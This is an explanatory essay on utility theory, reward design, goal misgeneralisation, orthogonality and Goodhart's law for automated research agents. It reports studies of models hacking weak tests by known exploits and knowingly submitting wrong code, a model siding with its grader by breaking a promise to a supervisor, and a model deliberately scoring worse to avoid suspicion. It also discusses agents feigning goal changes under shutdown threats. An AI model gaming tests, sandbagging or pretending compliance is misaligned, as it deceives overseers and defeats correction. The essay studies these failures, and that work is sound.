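The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. The theorem fixes *u* only up to its scale and origin, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no preference. With *u*(A) = 10 and *u*(C) = 30, B would have 26. The step from A to B is four times as large as the step from B to C in both versions, so that ratio is meaningful. C's utility is three times A's only in the second version, so it doesn't follow that C is three times as good as A. For the same reason, nobody can add up two people's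 utilities without first deciding how to match their scales, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

The theorem takes preferences over lotteries as given and shows that, if they satisfy its axioms, one function can summarise them. It doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer C to A, or to care about leaked emails.

Hard constraints cause no trouble when every result is certain, but they can violate the axioms when results are uncertain. Suppose a team will not accept any chance, however small, of running past 10 hours. It prefers D to A, and it rejects C, which takes 12 hours. Continuity requires some mixture of D and C to be exactly as good as A. But any chance of C makes the mixture unacceptable, and without that chance the mixture is D, which is better than A, so no mixture is exactly as good as A. A team that gave overrunning a very large but finite penalty would satisfy the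 axiom, but it would have to accept a small enough risk of overrunning.

A limit on the average can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small constructed example. The recipes provide another. Suppose a team wants the lowest average score from runs that average at most 10 hours. It prefers D to C, because C breaks the limit. Now suppose the team must choose between two coin tosses, one between C and A and the other between D and A. The first averages 8 hours and 0.965 bits per byte, and the second averages 6.5 hours and about 0.969. Both satisfy the limit, so the team prefers the first, which has the lower score. Mixing in A has reversed the team's preference, so its rule doesn't maximise an expected utility, though the rule isn't foolish.

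### Average scores and records

A metric ranks outcomes that are certain, but a utility function must also rank gambles, and the metric alone doesn't determine that ranking. Suppose the lowest score anyone has reached is 0.950 bits per byte. A safe change to the recipe would give 0.952 for certain. A risky change has a 10 per cent chance of giving 0.940 and a 90 per cent chance of giving 0.970, which averages 0.967.

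Someone who wants the best average score chooses the safe change, while someone who wants the best chance of a record chooses the risky one, because the safe change cannot set a record. Neither ever prefers a higher score to a lower one. They choose differently because the first has the utility function *u*(*x*) = −*x*, while the second has a function that equals 1 below 0.950 and 0 everywhere else.

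Autoresearch favours the risky change, even though its metric is a plain score, because a failed change is discarded and wastes only five minutes. The value of one experiment is its expected improvement on the current best. If that best is 0.950, the safe change yields no improvement, and the risky change yields 0.1 × 0.010, or 0.001 on average. A company about to spend months on a single large training run has to accept the result, so it might choose badly if it adopted the agent's preference for risky changes along with the agent's metric.

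### What a reward can express

A training recipe produces one result at the end, but an agent takes many actions, and reinforcement learning gives it a reward after each. The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. The related "reward is enough" hypothesis is about where intelligence comes from, rather than about goals.

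In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the claim for Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's current situation and what it does there. They considered tasks specified as a set of acceptable behaviours, a ranking of behaviours, or a ranking of the sequences of events that behaviours produce. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks that no Markov reward can convey to a reward-maximising agent. One such task is for a robot on a grid to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

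Suppose an agent runs two experiments, each with dataset X or Y, and should use the same dataset for both so that the results are comparable. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for using X and Y in the first experiment, and *c* and *d* the rewards for using them in the second. The two consistent plans earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*, and the two inconsistent plans earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair adds up to *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so the consistent plans can't both earn more than the inconsistent ones. For that to happen, the reward for the second experiment would have to depend on which dataset the agent used in the first. A Markov reward can do this only if the agent's current situation includes a record of that choice.

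Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or correctly report that none exists. They ran one algorithm on random tasks in small simulated environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable behaviours became less alike. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which of these environments the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to write a reward that works.

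Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when a reward is enough. If the reward may depend on the agent's whole history, the four axioms suffice. One pays the agent, after each step, the amount by which that step raised the utility of its history:

*r*(step after history *h*) = *u*(*h* followed by the step) − *u*(*h*)

These payments add up to the utility of the complete history, apart from a constant. The drawback is that computing them can take a perfect memory of everything that has happened. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom. It requires that putting a step *t* in front of two possible futures multiplies the difference in value between them by a number γ(*t*) between 0 and 1. The utility then has the form

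*u*(*t* followed by *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*)

The factor can shrink or remove a preference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. The task with two datasets requires a reversal, because using X for the second experiment is better if the first was on X and worse if the first was on Y.

Risk aversion can also violate the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to take 0 or 1 itself. Suppose its designer scores each plan by its average total minus three times the variance. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Taking the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. This better plan requires the agent to remember the first payment. The fix is again to let the agent observe that payment and let the reward depend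 on it.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had reached a similar result from a narrower starting point. They found that even rational, suitably memoryless preferences may require a second signal that multiplies later rewards, and that a plain sum of rewards is enough only if the preferences also satisfy an axiom of additivity. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) derives conditions for when a Markov reward can express tasks from the three classes in its title.

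These results limit step-by-step rewards more than they limit a research agent's final score. A program that reads the agent's complete log can easily check that both experiments used the same dataset.

More information doesn't help when the people who set the goal have no complete ranking of the options. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two things, such as an apple and a banana, from having no preference at all, as some philosophers say of justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward can't express goals that involve this lack of preference, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's goals. Several uncombined rewards can express more, but Bowling and colleagues note that the resulting preferences violate at least one axiom. Someone also still has to choose when each of two options scores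 higher on a different reward.

### Whether capable agents must have a utility function

The theorem describes what follows if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms. Some writers on AI risk also argue that a sufficiently capable AI's preferences will satisfy them, because an agent whose preferences don't will waste what it cares about. Yudkowsky gives a simple example of these "coherence arguments". Someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to exchange a mushroom slice for pineapple, then exchange the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. They now have the slice they started with and a penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better.

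Trading at inconsistent rates has the same effect. In another of his examples, Alice has eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with.

Yudkowsky concludes that if an agent isn't visibly defeating itself, we can view its behaviour as though it gave consistent values to the things it wants. He acknowledges that perfect consistency usually requires too much computation, but people probably couldn't spot the remaining mistakes of a machine far more capable than they are, so it would look to them like a utility maximiser. He adds that his argument doesn't reveal what the agent values, or show that it represents a particular number internally.

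The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes that theorems establish this. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he argues that no theorem states that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk pursuing a dominated strategy. The argument is weakest where it assumes completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between recipes B and C, because it has no view on whether five hours are worth 0.01 bits per byte. Let B′ be a version of B that takes an hour longer. The agent prefers B to B′, but it may have no preference between C and B′ either. It could then swap B for C and C for B′, ending up with a worse recipe than it started with.

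The agent can avoid this loss by filling the gap in its preferences, but it can also follow a rule never to accept an option worse than one it has already given up. After giving up B, it refuses B′ and keeps C. Its preferences are still incomplete, so no single utility function describes them.

One reader replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that Yudkowsky had claimed only that avoiding a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour goes with a particular kind of consistency. That weaker claim holds, and the pizza example supports it. But Thornley is right that it doesn't show that an agent must have a single utility function, because the agent with the gap never behaves in a self-defeating way.

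Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that a capable AI will look like a utility maximiser but argues that this tells us little. His *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows that any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function gives the agent 1 point at each step for doing what it would do after the history so far, and 0 for doing anything else. A robot that only twitches maximises the utility function that rewards those exact twitches. It would be odd to say that this robot wants anything, even though nobody can exploit it.

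The construction works because it assigns utilities to whole histories. If utilities could depend only on the state of the world at one moment, the person with the pizza would be making a mistake by paying for exchanges that lead back to the same pizza. If utilities depend on histories, that person may simply have liked the exchanges. Restricting utilities to momentary states would give the claim more content, but Shah argues that such functions leave out things people care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI would have one.

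If he is right, we can't predict whether an AI will gather resources, resist being switched off or exploit a badly written score just from knowing that it has a utility function. We also need to know what kind of function it has. Shah expects that a system which explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. The recipe function *U* takes one line, while the twitching robot's function is as long as a complete list of its twitches.

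Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that the arguments still describe a pressure, even if they don't prove where it must end. An agent that cares about some outcomes, and notices that its inconsistencies make it lose them, has a reason to remove those inconsistencies. The twitching robot loses nothing by twitching, so it is under no such pressure. Grace's reply therefore works for agents that already care about outcomes to some degree. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* likewise accepts Shah's logic but argues that it misses a connection between coherence and goals.

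Whether an AI cares about outcomes depends largely on how people build it. Shah agrees that nobody would deliberately build the twitching robot, and objects only to inferring goals from intelligence alone. Training can supply the missing premise, because when developers reward an agent for a lower loss or a passed test, behaviour that goes round in circles earns less reward, and training tends to remove it. This gives us reason to expect research agents to become good at producing high scores, but leaves open whether they will come to want the score, the result it measures, or something else that was correlated with both in training.

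## Finding out whether the AI pursues the score it is given

Giving a research agent a utility function does not guarantee that the agent will pursue what the function measures. What it pursues depends partly on where the score enters the system. A search loop uses the score to decide what to keep, a trained network was shaped by a reward during training, and a prompted agent reads about the score in its instructions.

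### Search loops, trained networks and prompted agents

A search loop keeps whatever scores best. Karpathy's autoresearch, for example, compares two numbers to decide whether to keep a change. If he reversed the comparison, the next run would keep changes that made the model worse. The comparison fully describes how the loop selects changes, so we don't need to attribute any further goal to it.

A trained network's relation to its score is less direct. During training, the reward changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Afterward, the weights usually stay fixed, and the network can run where nobody computes a reward. *Two notions of a goal* points out that such a system learns and chooses actions at separate times, whereas people do both at once. The trained network may aim at something other than the reward.

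A prompted agent learns about the score from text. It might try to raise the score, do what it thinks whoever wrote the instructions wanted, or ignore them. Its earlier training determines which of these it does.

Autoresearch combines all three, because its loop selects among changes proposed by a prompted language model, which its developer will usually have trained with rewards. The loop can favour a misleading change even if the model was trying to make a real improvement. A model that pursued a low score for its own sake could also look for faults in the evaluation.

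Changing one part of the system at a time helps to distinguish these cases. New scoring code changes what the loop keeps, but it can't affect the agent's first proposal. A new description of the score can change what a prompted agent attempts, even if the scoring code stays the same. For a trained network, testers need situations that separate the reward from the things that usually occur with it. They could offer the agent one change that improves the model without affecting the score, and another that improves only the score. An agent that repeatedly and knowingly chose the second change would be pursuing the score.

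Reading the AI's reasoning is easier but less conclusive, because an AI can mention a grader that has no effect on its answer or respond to one it never mentions. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used requests in which the user claims to be one of the AI's graders. Its instructions for judging the AI's reasoning distinguish between mentioning the grader, giving the grader as a reason to answer, and suspecting a test.

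### Turner's argument about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner made the main case against assuming that trained networks pursue reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce such agents, because a reward strengthens whatever processing led to the rewarded action, and that processing is usually about the task.

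Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so the reward makes it better at recognising rubbish and more inclined to pick it up. Later the robot works out that the button changes its behaviour. Turner asks why it would then seize the button, when no past reward has strengthened a desire to press it. A robot that wanted clean floors would also foresee that pressing the button could turn it into one that only presses buttons and leaves the rubbish where it is.

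One objection is that training favours agents that collect a lot of reward, so it should favour agents that want reward. Turner replies that training just as strongly favours everything that coincides with the reward. If an agent gets its reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim. This reply shows that we can't infer what an agent wants from how training selects it, but it doesn't show which of these things the agent will end up wanting.

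Another objection is that some algorithms provably converge on the behaviour that earns the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes the value of a rewarding situation back to those that lead to it. Turner answers that the same guarantee would imply that a person would cross the world for cocaine if it were rewarding enough. He argues that the guarantee doesn't apply to agents in the real world because an agent that tried every action even once would soon destroy itself.

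Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without learning a model of how the world responds. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Each can be right about some systems. A program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the best one is built to pursue predicted reward.

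Language models are a harder case for Turner's argument, and he wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from one. The rubbish robot had no thoughts about reward, so training could not strengthen them. A language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests before reinforcement learning begins, so it may think about its grader early on. By Turner's account, a high reward would then strengthen that thought. He also acknowledged that training on a broad range of tasks could favour thinking about reward, because it helps with tasks as different as mazes and sonnets, whereas skill at mazes helps with only one of them.

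### CoinRun and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known experiment on what a network learns to pursue. The researchers trained small networks, which had no concept of reward, to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

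The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent in a new environment keeps its skills but earns little reward, because it acts as though it had a different objective from the one in training. CoinRun's reward function was exactly what the researchers intended, unlike the points in the boat race, which were at fault.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's behaviour. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward *R*, and the other as a device *d* that follows fixed rules without a goal. If τ is the sequence of events that the agent produces, then

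*p*(τ, agent) = Σ *p*(τ given *R*) × *η*(*R*), summed over possible rewards

*p*(τ, device) = Σ *p*(τ given *d*) × *η*(*d*), summed over possible devices

Here *η* is the prior probability of each reward or device. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward and the goal-directed explanation makes its behaviour more probable on average. An agent that got stuck on the first obstacle would also earn little, but its behaviour wouldn't be evidence of any goal. Calculating these sums is impractical for most networks, so the researchers checked the definition only in a simple grid world.

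Other games produced similar results. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. Another agent trained in mazes where keys were scarce and earned rewards for opening chests with them. In mazes with plenty of keys, it routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although spare keys earned nothing.

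More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels made the CoinRun agent far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reported correct generalisation from an agent that kept learning in the altered levels without reward information. It also found that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time and that the standard agent did only slightly better. An agent can therefore collect many coins mostly by running into them, so the count alone does not show that it is pursuing them.

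The CoinRun result supports Turner's argument, since the agent ran past the only thing that had ever earned it a reward. It also shows that a correct reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. The experiment is weaker evidence about current language models, which know what a coin is and can read an instruction to collect it. Their developers face a different problem, which is that a model capable of understanding the task may also recognize that it is being tested.

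### How a model learns what its tests accept

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked how that understanding developed. They trained language models on programming problems and rewarded them for the share of tests their programs passed. The tests were incomplete, and a program could exploit them in three known ways: by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by stopping the test run early, or by adding a file that alters how the tests behave. The researchers used a complete set of tests, which played no part in the main training run, to check whether the programs worked. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80 per cent on the weak tests and under 10 per cent on the complete ones.

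They divided proxy reward internalisation into three abilities: judging whether a program solves the problem, predicting whether the weak tests will accept it, and explaining how it could pass without solving the problem. They looked for these abilities in three places:

- The model's written reasoning during training, which two other AI models scored from 0 to 5 for each ability.
- The model's answers to direct questions about a fixed set of programs, scored in the same way.
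- The model's internal activity just before it answered those questions.

In the main experiment, the abilities appeared in order in a model with 14 billion weights. Its answers to the direct questions passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27 of training, for predicting the tests at about step 47, and for explaining an exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking began at about step 164. By the end, the model passed 86 per cent of the weak tests and 12 per cent of the complete ones. The direct questions also revealed abilities that did not appear in the model's written reasoning, including nearly a third of its recognition of exploits.

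The model also became less likely to defend the hacks. When it considered a fixed set of them at step 40, it defended them as correct solutions 82 per cent of the time. By step 200 this had fallen to 14 per cent, and the model acknowledged that the output was wrong 74 per cent of the time. In one example from step 140, it noted that its program did not solve the problem, predicted that the tests would accept it anyway, and submitted it.

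Beigi and colleagues combined the abilities into one measure, the share of fixed hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three. This measure predicted later behaviour better than the current rate of hacking did. Some versions of the model that scored high but hacked less than 5 per cent of the time were hacking 37 per cent of the time 20 steps later. Versions that scored low but already hacked 15 to 30 per cent of the time reached only 25 per cent.

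The measure also seemed to depend on the model's size:

| Model size (billions of weights) | Combined measure at the end | Share of hacks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 48% |
| 14 | 0.78 | 65% |

The researchers describe this change as threshold-like. They didn't test any models between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, so it could be a steep slope rather than a threshold. It might also occur at a different size with a different set of weaknesses. Models from two other families gave similar results at 7 to 8 billion parameters.

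These numbers measure knowledge better than motives. For example, one of the direct questions is whether a program could pass limited tests despite failing the task, and an honest security tester would also do well on it. An instruction-following version of Llama 3 had the highest combined measure in the comparison, 0.82, but hacked less than the other instruction-following models.

Changing the reward part-way through training provided better evidence about the link between knowledge and behaviour. At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and gave the copies different rewards without telling them. When only one weakness was still rewarded, it soon accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of hacks. When the reward came from the complete tests, hacking fell from 40 to 6 per cent within 20 steps and then to 3 per cent, but the combined measure hardly moved. After 80 steps the researchers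 restored the weak tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

Better tests thus changed the model's behaviour without removing its knowledge. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes behaviour, since each change took effect only after further training. It doesn't show whether the model hacked out of habit or because it expected a reward from the tests. Suppressing the internal activity associated with the three abilities cut hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary coding, so the knowledge contributed to the hacking. Suppression also produced more ordinary failures, so the researchers don't consider it a clean remedy.

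### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested motives more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that implied opposite grader preferences, then gave both copies the same task. They didn't simply state the preferences in a prompt, because the model might recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

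They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capabilities training, before any safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did so.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
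| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference to the grader's, so the late version usually sided with the grader against the company. The researchers also invented preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more often as training went on. When the documents gave conflicting preferences to other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the model's behaviour changed little during training. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become more responsive to all documents.

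The same method detected reward hacking in a copy of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had been trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the copy, compared with 33 in the original.

The results count against the view that trained models don't care about reward at all, but they don't show that o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. Breaking the promise both finished the job and pleased the grader, so the model never had to choose reward over the task. The coding-style tests come closer to testing that choice, because the user wanted one style and the grader another, but the program could still do its job in either style. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish wanting approval for its own sake from wanting it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

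That distinction matters once an agent has reason to hide something. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. An agent that gives up part of its score to avoid attention isn't simply maximising that score.

### Intelligence and final goals

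The coding model that submitted a program it knew to be wrong was small by current standards, with 14 billion weights. According to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom formulated in 2012, almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake) is compatible with high intelligence. If so, even a far more intelligent system would not necessarily recognise a bad objective as a mistake and stop pursuing it.

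In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't function. He sets such goals aside and claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

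He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that, for some goal, no efficient agent could exist, even if a being with unlimited intelligence and resources tried to design one. They must also believe that a human society with a million years and a strong motive would fail to design one. The society couldn't even pursue the goal effectively itself, since a society acting together would count as such an agent. These claims are hard to accept when the goal is making paperclips or lowering a loss.

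Armstrong's argument refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good goals. It gives little indication of which goals AI systems will probably have, because developers don't choose at random from all possible goals. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI when they infer that it is likely from the fact that it is possible. Armstrong himself says that the orthogonality thesis is useful to developers mainly as a warning that they can't count on intelligence to supply the right goal.

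### Understanding what people meant

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore objected to the usual story in which people tell an AI to maximise human pleasure and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that a machine so confused about its instruction would be confused about everything else too, and would never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

The standard reply is that the machine may know exactly what people meant and not care. It would use its knowledge of their intentions, like the rest of its knowledge, to pursue whatever goal it has. In a small example of this, the coding model wrote that its program did not solve the problem, but submitted it because it would pass the tests. The reply therefore refutes the claim that understanding an instruction is enough to make a system follow its intended meaning.

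Loosemore's argument is stronger against stories in which a brilliant machine misreads a sentence. Defenders of the reply used to add that programmers must write the AI's goal before it is clever enough to help them state it. That point applied best to an AI with a hand-written goal. A language model understands ordinary instructions before developers train it to act on them, so they can try to train it to do what people mean. They still need a reward that distinguishes doing what people mean from appearing to do it, and Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn to follow the grader over people's intent when the two conflict.

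### Why an agent might protect its goal

An AI may have a reason to keep its goal even if it understands that its makers regret that goal. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that agents will generally try to preserve their final goals. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains why, using the example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which is considering whether to protect ecosystems instead. It can only compare the two goals by how many paperclips would result from each. Switching would usually result in fewer, so it keeps its original goal.

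The argument concerns final goals, and a metric need not be one. Suppose a research agent discovers that its validation text has leaked into the training data. If its final goal is to help the team build a better model, a low score was only a means to that, and the agent will report the leak and ask for new text. If its final goal is the score itself, the leak gives it an easy way to achieve that goal. The agent recognises the fault in both cases, but greater intelligence helps it correct its objective only if it already has a further goal that the objective fails to serve.

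In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that this reasoning uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent AI would escape human control requires general intelligence, which covers every human ability, including reflection on goals and ethics. The orthogonality thesis requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They question why an AI intelligent enough to work out everything relevant to escaping control would stop before working out that its goals deserve reflection.

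Häggström accepts that such an AI could reflect on its goals, but he argues that reflection would not usually change them, because the AI would judge the alternatives by the goal it already had. He considers Müller and Cannon's example of a superintelligent Go player that asks itself whether killing everyone has negative utility. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the answer is no. If it means more suffering, the player can agree that killing everyone would increase suffering and still not care. In his view, all this reasoning serves one goal or another, so instrumental intelligence is enough for both parts of the argument.

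This answers the charge of equivocation, provided the AI has a stable final goal. Häggström is less convincing on whether it would have one. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maker couldn't discover that ecosystems matter more and change its mind. Häggström replied that an AI which did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That is true by definition, but it doesn't establish whether real AI systems will have such final goals. Häggström concedes that his reply is somewhat circular.

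Häggström sees one way intelligence might lead to better goals. Objective moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to discover them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Häggström doubts that all three hold but thinks it would be unreasonable to rule this out. Even if they do hold, people might not be safe, because the true morality could favour replacing them with something that feels more pleasure. He also mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested by Armstrong, that the goals of AI systems drift over time towards a limited number of end points.

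Müller and Cannon's objection is weaker against the more modest claim that a badly specified objective can do harm. They accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. A research agent that pursues a flawed score would fit that description even if it were not superintelligent.

### Changing a goal for strategic reasons

Even a perfectly rational agent does not always preserve its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an agent may replace its utility function because of how others will respond. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100, and both get nothing if they fail. An agent that visibly gave itself a strong aversion to receiving less than $80 would probably get $80, but if both agents did this, neither would get anything.

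An agent may have reason to change its goal rather than just behave as though it had, because the other agent may be able to tell the difference. The change makes sense only if the agent expects it to serve its old utility function better, cares how others will treat it, and has a utility function they can at least partly observe. An AI far more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change.

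Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weak version is that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment, and the strong version is that almost any combination is possible in every environment. They don't dispute the weak version, but they argue that the strong version is false because competition could push sufficiently intelligent agents away from their original goals. In an extremely competitive environment, the agents that survived might end up with nearly the same utility function.

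Their argument refutes the claim that a capable agent would never change its goal, but it gives little reason to hope that the agent would correct a mistaken one, because the agent changes its goal to serve the one it already has. A series of such changes can even work against the original goal. In one of their examples, a paperclip maximiser agrees to value thumbtacks equally to form an alliance. Later, a powerful rival that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens the alliance with war. Under its new utility function, the first agent gains enough from extra thumbtacks to accept a third function that counts paperclips as bad.

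The same reasoning applies to an agent whose developers threaten to switch it off unless it adopts their goals. It might adopt them if the developers could detect pretence. But successfully pretending to adopt them would serve its old goals better, so good behaviour under that threat would be weak evidence that its goals had changed.

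## Estimating how far a proxy can be optimised

A score can mislead research even if nothing in the system has its own goals, because a search loop also keeps changes that the score wrongly favours. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) uses the term "proxy-quality gap" for the difference between a computable score and the true quality of research. Mathematical results about this gap range from a harmless overestimate to unlimited loss, mostly because they assume different things about the score's errors.

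### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms of the law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart. Each form has a counterpart in machine learning research:

- Regressional: the score is the true value plus some error, so choosing a high score also tends to choose a lucky error. If an agent trains the same model from 100 random starting points and reports the best result, part of that result is luck.
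- Extremal: the score tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. The loss after five minutes of training may be a good guide to the loss after a week for most models. A search that pushes the five-minute loss as low as possible may settle on a tiny model that learns quickly and then stops improving.
- Causal: someone raises the score in a way that bypasses the goal. Good papers often contain many ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method to see whether it mattered, because careful researchers run them. Ordering an agent to run more ablations doesn't make it more careful.
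- Adversarial: another agent exploits the score for its own ends. If a company rewards an agent for every bug it finds in the training code, the agent may plant bugs so that it can find them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

The causal form depends on someone changing the score rather than just selecting by it. A reader who picks the existing papers with the most ablations will still tend to find better papers. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that the forms often occur together.

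*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional form as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the same form unavoidable, which is compatible because a correction improves the estimate without removing the error. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, since the relationship between score and goal may change sharply once the search moves beyond familiar cases.

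### Selecting on noise

Suppose an experiment appears to show an improvement *u*, which is the sum of the true improvement *v* and an independent error *e*. If *v* and *e* both follow normal distributions with mean zero, then

expected *v* given *u* = *u* × var(*v*) / (var(*v*) + var(*e*))

Here var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. For normal variables, the best prediction of *v* from *u* is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of *v* and *u* divided by var(*u*). The covariance equals var(*v*) because the error is unrelated to *v*.

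For example, suppose the true effects of an agent's changes have a standard deviation of 0.001 bits per byte, and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of 0.002. The fraction is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. A change that appears to lower the score by 0.005 will on average lower it by 0.001.

Suppose the agent tries 100 changes that have no real effect. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best change appears about 0.005 better. The formula gives the right answer here too, an expected improvement of zero, because var(*v*) is zero. The apparent improvement grows slowly as the agent tries more changes. The best of 1,000 changes with no effect appears about 0.0065 better, and the best of 10,000 about 0.0077.

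If the differences in score were pure noise, autoresearch would keep about four changes in 100 experiments and six in 700. Karpathy's run found 20 changes in 700 experiments, and they also improved a larger model, so noise alone is unlikely to explain them.

The regressional form makes a result look better than it is, but it doesn't make the highest score a bad choice, because the fraction in the formula is never negative and so a higher score never lowers the expected true value. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that nearly the same formula holds when the error isn't normal but stays within narrow limits.

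Repeating experiments can lead to larger true gains as well as more accurate estimates of them. Averaging four runs of each change halves the noise and raises the fraction from 0.2 to 0.5. With a budget of 100 runs, an agent that tries 25 changes four times each can expect a true gain of about 0.0014 from the change that scores best, compared with 0.0011 if it tries 100 changes once each.

These calculations require an estimate of the noise, which a team can get by training several models with the same unchanged recipe. They also assume that the errors are independent. If a change happens to suit the particular validation text, the same error will recur in every run, and averaging won't remove it.

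### Rare but very large errors

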